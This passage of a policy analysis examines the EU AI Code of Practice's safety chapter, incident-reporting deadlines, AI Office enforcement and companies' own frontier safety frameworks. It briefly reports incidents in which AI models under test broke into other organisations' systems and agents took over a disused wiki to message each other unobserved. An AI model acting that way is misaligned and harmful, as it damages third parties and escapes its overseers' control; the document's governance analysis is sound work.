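A company can't meet a reporting deadline for an incident it hasn't noticed, so Signatories must look for incidents in media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders about any channels for reporting incidents. According to a recital, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

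The chapter relies on the Act's definition of "serious incident". Article 3(49) lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies to a breach only if it also causes one of the listed harms, although the chapter's separate category for breaches would then have little effect.

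### Two OpenAI cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. If the chapter's deadlines apply to models under test, the five-day deadline fairly clearly covers this incident, since the models attacked another company's infrastructure.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The notification came before 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* linked to an earlier story about it. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline, because neither the exact date of the notification nor the date the company learned of its models' involvement is known.

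The German wiki case is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that researchers found agents run by OpenAI had taken over a disused German-language wiki. Over two months, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts there as messages to each other. The incident happened in the spring, but OpenAI confirmed it only on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when.

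Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company said anything. If "weeks" means at least two, they knew by 22 August. A five-day deadline would then have expired by 27 August and a 15-day deadline by 6 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly. OpenAI may have filed in time, because a company can report to the AI Office long before it tells the public.

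Neither deadline clearly applied. Taking over someone else's website could count as a cyberattack, but the chapter covers only serious breaches, and the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The 15-day deadline requires serious harm or an infringement of fundamental-rights law, and it is hard to find either in posts on a disused site. A company must report even if it only suspects that its model caused an event in the table, but the event must have happened.

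Misbehaviour without demonstrable harm is closer to what the glossary calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. The AI Office can still learn of them through the Model Report, which the provider must update if a near miss materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The provider has a reasonable time to write the update and must send it within five business days of approving it internally. This route is slower than an incident report and depends on the provider admitting a problem with its earlier justification. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, which would close most of this gap.

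### Do the rules cover a model under test?

Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

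Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, reach a different conclusion about this case but a similar one about the future. They argue that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that later incidents may not be. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the model "chiefly responsible" was an internal research model that it never released. Both claims could be true if a released model also took part, because Article 55 would then apply much more clearly than it would to an incident involving only unreleased models.

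The chapter's wording favours reporting a breach that happens during testing. In Commitment 9, signatories, including OpenAI, promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the first recital says includes development before a model is on the market. It would be odd to read the promise as excluding such a breach, especially as the chapter lists a model's theft of its own weights among the events to report, and a model could do that as easily before release as after.

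But the promise has two limits. The recital refers to development before and after a model "has been placed on the market", which implies that the model is released at some point. A research model that stays inside the company may never have a lifecycle in this sense. The chapter also can't extend the Act. If the exemption applies, a signatory that fails to report has broken its commitment, but the Commission could fine it only if it had also breached the Act. A company that hasn't signed has made no such commitment.

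Küsters therefore has the better argument, on the Act's wording, about incidents that involve only unreleased models. An accidental escape from an internal test probably doesn't fall under Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions, because the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory.

One part of the chapter partly avoids the problem. A provider must reconsider the Model Report of a *released* model after a serious incident or near miss involving another model with materially similar capabilities and tendencies. If the internal model resembled a product that OpenAI already sold, the breach could oblige the company to update that product's report, even if the breach was exempt. The AI Office would learn what the incident implied for the released model, though perhaps not everything that happened in the test.

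Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify the position through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use, and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which EU rules don't currently do. But on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the existing rules as perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

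### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a provider's practices and clarifies what it expects. It held these throughout the first year, and according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* they remain its first tool of choice. Where they aren't enough, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

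- request information;
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require the provider to mitigate a risk;
- have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above EUR 500 million, and for a company with turnover of EUR 20 billion it comes to EUR 600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing corrective measures or for answering a request with incomplete information.

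The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before enforcement began, reports that 40 people work on AI safety. That is nearly six for each of the roughly seven signatories the chapter affects in practice, but the same people presumably also deal with Meta and other companies that haven't signed. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), advises them.

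Outside help matters because the companies supply most of the evidence. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, which OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

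### From information requests to possible proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv reported only that they were sent "this week". Some later coverage that calls October the first test of enforcement is referring to further requests about specific incidents.

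The August requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety and security. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. These questions closely follow the chapter's requirements on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't written to every developer of such models, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

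Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal enquiries, so that number is a poor guide to how many companies the AI Office is examining on safety.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that each document was titled "Simple request for information". A company that doesn't reply can receive a second request, and it can be fined if it ignores that one.

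Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model under test had broken into the systems of three other organisations. The two companies had earlier volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

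Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes the questions in more detail, though it is unclear whether they were part of the October requests or a later round. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

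Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

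Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission then wouldn't have to prove that a company reported too late, but it would still have to overcome Article 2(8), which exempts the testing itself as well as the reporting of what goes wrong. OpenAI could also invoke the leniency that the Commission promised signatories until August 2026, because the Hugging Face breach took place before then. The Commission would probably have a stronger case over anything the companies failed to correct in their released models after that date.

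## Does the chapter turn companies' own safety policies into rules?

AI companies were writing policies for severe risks before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed, and Google DeepMind published the third in May 2024. The chapter's tiers, tests and safeguards are a lot like the ones in these policies, and Anthropic thinks this is not a coincidence.

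When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's Frameworks "build upon" its own safety policy. In February 2026, it wrote that the principles behind such policies had helped to inform early AI rules in California, New York and the EU (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call company policies a foundation for regulation and name the EU AI Act as an example.

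Anthropic has an interest in this account, because one aim of its policy was to influence the law. Williams and Freund offer no evidence for their claim, though they are probably well informed, since they thank Markus Anderljung, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, for his comments. The claim fits the chapter better than the Act, because Article 55 of the Act contains no capability thresholds.

### The shared pattern

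Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The chapter has the same steps:

| Step | Anthropic's policy before 2026 | The chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | For example, the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | A systemic risk tier (Measure 4.1) |
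| Test | Evidence that the model is far enough from the threshold | Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) |
| Safeguards | "ASL-3" protections, including filters on inputs and outputs and tighter security for the weights | A description of the safeguards needed at each tier (Measure 1.1) |
| If safeguards are missing | An implied promise to pause | A ban on proceeding while the risk is unacceptable (Measure 4.2) |

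The Code's drafters could have taken capability thresholds from Anthropic, from several other companies, or from commitments made in Seoul. Every policy that METR studied in August 2024 used such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At an international summit in Seoul that May, six months before the first draft of the Code, sixteen companies had promised to publish such policies.

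### How much did companies already do?

The most systematic search for precedents is by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, mainly safety policies and the model cards that accompany releases, for passages relevant to the safety and security part of the third draft (Commitments II.1 to II.16). For most of the draft's measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

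This shows that the drafters were mostly working with familiar ideas, but not that the measures were common practice. Five companies out of more than a dozen is less than 40%, and a relevant quote can be much weaker than the measure it matches. For example, a company's statement that it may consult outside experts is relevant to external evaluation but doesn't promise any. Stelling and colleagues caution that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance.

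The paper also came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the final text replaced the draft. Many of the draft's measures stayed in the final text, but the one on external assessment changed considerably. Some of the company documents may also have been written with the Code in mind. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy, dates from April 2025, a month after the Code's third draft.

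In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared parts of the final text with the policies of five US developers. Its tables cover fewer measures but show larger gaps. All five companies had some way of deciding about releases, though xAI's was vague and its policy didn't define how the company reached those decisions. xAI also argued in the policy that a model's expected benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified.

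The companies differed more on who supervises these decisions. At OpenAI, the leadership could overrule the internal group that advises on safeguards, and a board committee could overrule the leadership. Anthropic gave its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, a role in reviewing decisions. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's policy and no audit function in either xAI's or Meta's. The audits it lists for Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern security, whereas the chapter's assurance role covers the whole process for managing systemic risk.

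The Future of Life Institute found that none of the five companies had a public framework for reporting serious incidents. Some had internal response plans, and OpenAI put a version of one into practice when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Several published reports on how criminals and state-backed groups misused their models, but companies choose what goes into these reports and when to publish them.

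Putting the two comparisons together with the chapter's text gives roughly this picture:

| The chapter's requirement | Closest precedent in company policies | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and matching safeguards | Capability thresholds, used widely | Tiers are compulsory for four named risks |
| No proceeding at unacceptable risk | Anthropic's implied promise to pause | No exception for what competitors do |
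| Safety margin | Anthropic adding safeguards when test results were unclear | The company must set a margin and justify it to the AI Office |
| Unredacted documents for a regulator | Anthropic telling the US government when a model needed stronger protections | The regulator gets the full reasoning |
| Oversight, monitoring and assurance roles | Partial versions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A defined set of roles for every signatory |
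| Incident reports | No public reporting framework | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

Under its old policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Measure 4.2 has no such exception, so on paper the chapter is stricter than the policy it supposedly codifies.

The requirement to assess manipulation also went beyond some signatories' own policies. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the chapter came out, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that the chapter was the reason.

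The chapter mainly leaves companies to decide the content of the tiers and the size of the margin. METR's sample framework makes this division unusually clear, because its November 2025 version marks which passages derive from the Code, which from California's law and which from neither. The Code supplies most of the headings and procedures. But the August version notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the sample tiers or their safeguards, and refers companies to existing research for more. METR also says it doesn't believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company that copied it could still fall short of Commitment 1.

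### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for the AI Office. They could have sent the policies they already had if the chapter had simply made company policies binding.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect. The company uses the framework to comply with that law and "other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In the announcement, Anthropic praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

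Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped one of its own promises. Its old policy had implied that it would stop if it couldn't keep its models' risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer promises this, on the grounds that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

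Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy. The old policy required protection of the weights against state-level attackers at higher capability levels, but Anthropic now only recommends this to the industry. The new version also drops references to radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, although cyber had never been a full category. Its governance commitments no longer include the promise to notify the US government.

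By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In February, a model reached the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic may well have good reasons for such changes, and it records the changes in a public changelog. Under Measures 1.3 and 1.4, the AI Office must also receive each new version of the Framework, unredacted, within five business days of its confirmation.

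The compliance framework moved in the opposite direction. The December announcement doesn't mention manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic listed it among the risks the framework covers. Its two documents now differ considerably, and OpenAI's compliance document has gaps of its own:

| Risk required by the chapter | Anthropic's voluntary policy | Anthropic's compliance framework | OpenAI's compliance framework |
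|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes, with tiers |
| Radiological and nuclear | No | Yes | Yes, but the tiers focus on biological and chemical threats |
| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes, with tiers |
| Loss of control | Partly, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Yes | Yes, with largely exploratory tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Yes, but without tiers |

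Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than the chapter in some respects. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that add significant risk, including at least those it uses for large-scale autonomous research. The chapter requires a Model Report only for a model that goes on the market, and the public may never see more than a summary. Williams and Freund consider the contents of the two kinds of report broadly consistent. Anthropic traces its Risk Reports to a document from May 2025, before the final Code, so it is hard to say which influenced the other.

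### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. OpenAI's approach is still based on its Preparedness Framework, and the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. In the EU, OpenAI must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, and the new document serves as the public summary of it.

Much of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the chapter closely. Under the framework, the company documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail, as Measure 7.2 requires. The framework cites the chapter's appendix on similarly safe models by number. It also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's EU provider, oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, though it is unclear how much a subsidiary's board can do about a launch that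 the US leadership wants.

OpenAI's tiers are less precise. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. METR's sample cyber tier, by comparison, starts at a fixed success rate on hacking tasks. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model has reached a tier, but it doesn't publish them here, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment". Whether the tiers are measurable, as Measure 4.1 requires, depends on those scores, which the AI Office can ask to see.

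The missing manipulation tiers are harder to explain as something the summary left out, because OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and is still in the early stages of an approach to manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which could be right for influence operations, since they often become visible only in use. But the chapter requires both a risk estimate and tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI's published approach seems to fall short here.

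The release condition is closer to Measure 4.2. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. But the framework covers models used solely inside the company in only "some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, while the chapter normally requires such input for evaluations.

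### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

OpenAI's framework mentions risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. This could easily be read as a narrow definition of systemic risk, but the figures closely resemble California's definition of a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy both California's law and the EU's.

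As a minimum, they would be much narrower than the Act's definition. If a model contributed to 40 separate attacks that killed ten people each, 400 people would die, but no single incident would pass 50 deaths. An AI-driven campaign that swung an election might kill nobody and damage no property, but the Act's definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

However, the figures are better read as examples than as a minimum, because OpenAI's definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those above the figures. Elsewhere, OpenAI states that "systemic" risks mean both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU Act, and its description of manipulation includes election interference.

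A more serious question is whether OpenAI's framework covers enough risks. It currently addresses only the four risks the chapter names, but the chapter also requires companies to search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI describes a general process for identifying risks, and may have considered others and rejected them. If so, the reasons belong in its Model Reports, which outsiders can't read in full.

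### The other signatories

Google DeepMind has revised its public framework twice since the chapter appeared. The September 2025 version describes explicit decisions about whether risks are acceptable, which Commitment 4 also covers. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds another set of capability levels to track in some areas. An analysis of that update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and stronger security standard but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on the company's own judgment.

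xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also published policies, according to METR's December 2025 list. Mistral AI wasn't on the list. It may have a Framework that only the AI Office has seen, since the chapter doesn't always require publication. For a company without a policy of its own, though, the chapter can't be codifying anything. It would be the reason the policy exists.

xAI is an awkward case for a different reason. It published the policy that the Future of Life Institute examined about three weeks after announcing that it would sign the chapter, yet the institute found neither the oversight nor the assurance role in it. The company may have assigned those roles elsewhere or since. Its public policy was at least a poor guide to what it had just agreed to do.

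### A minimum standard or an official stamp?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the final Code would probably make companies' practices safer. Anthropic's 2026 changes to its voluntary policy partly test this prediction. The company removed several risk categories and the implied promise to pause, but as a signatory it still had to assess those risks and still couldn't proceed with a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. This is decent evidence that the chapter can work as a minimum standard. It doesn't prove that the chapter changed what Anthropic did, because the company also studies cyber risks outside its voluntary policy. A signatory can also withdraw from the Code, which would leave it with only the less detailed duties of Article 55.

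The harder test would come if Anthropic used its new reasoning to justify a release. Under its voluntary policy, it may conclude that the risk from AI across the industry is high and still release a model, partly because its own models add little to that risk. It promises to say so openly if this happens and to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

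Measures 4.1 and 4.2 mention neither benefits nor competitors. A provider could try to write both into its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to explain how those criteria *ensure* that the risk is acceptable. That would be very difficult if it had publicly reported that the absolute risk from its own model was high. The chapter may discourage the frankness that Williams and Freund welcome in the new policy. Anthropic worried that its old policy had a similar effect, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

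The same history also supports the other reading, that the chapter makes company-written standards official. The chapter adopted the if-then design in July 2025. Seven months later Anthropic, which pioneered the design, reported serious trouble with it. Anthropic had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels too rigid, and prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their models are safe.

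The chapter deals with this better than might be expected. Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description of future safeguards, and the safety margin gives a company a reason to treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold. OpenAI has done this when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached one. The Model Report must already contain a detailed argument. But the chapter can't supply a better test, and if a company designed the best available test of its own model, the AI Office may have little to compare it with.

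Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as the state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that providers' acceptance of a method shouldn't determine whether it qualifies. Under the memo's proposal, academics, civil society and independent experts could propose better methods. The AI Office, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, would judge whether each method is feasible, proportionate and open to independent checking, and keep a register of those that pass.

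This would considerably weaken the second reading for companies' methods, but less so for their tiers, because a register of methods cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Companies are also still trying to shape future rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers based on four categories of risk, including biological weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. But it also proposed making developers answer to a government agency with the power to act on their test results, which a voluntary policy cannot provide.
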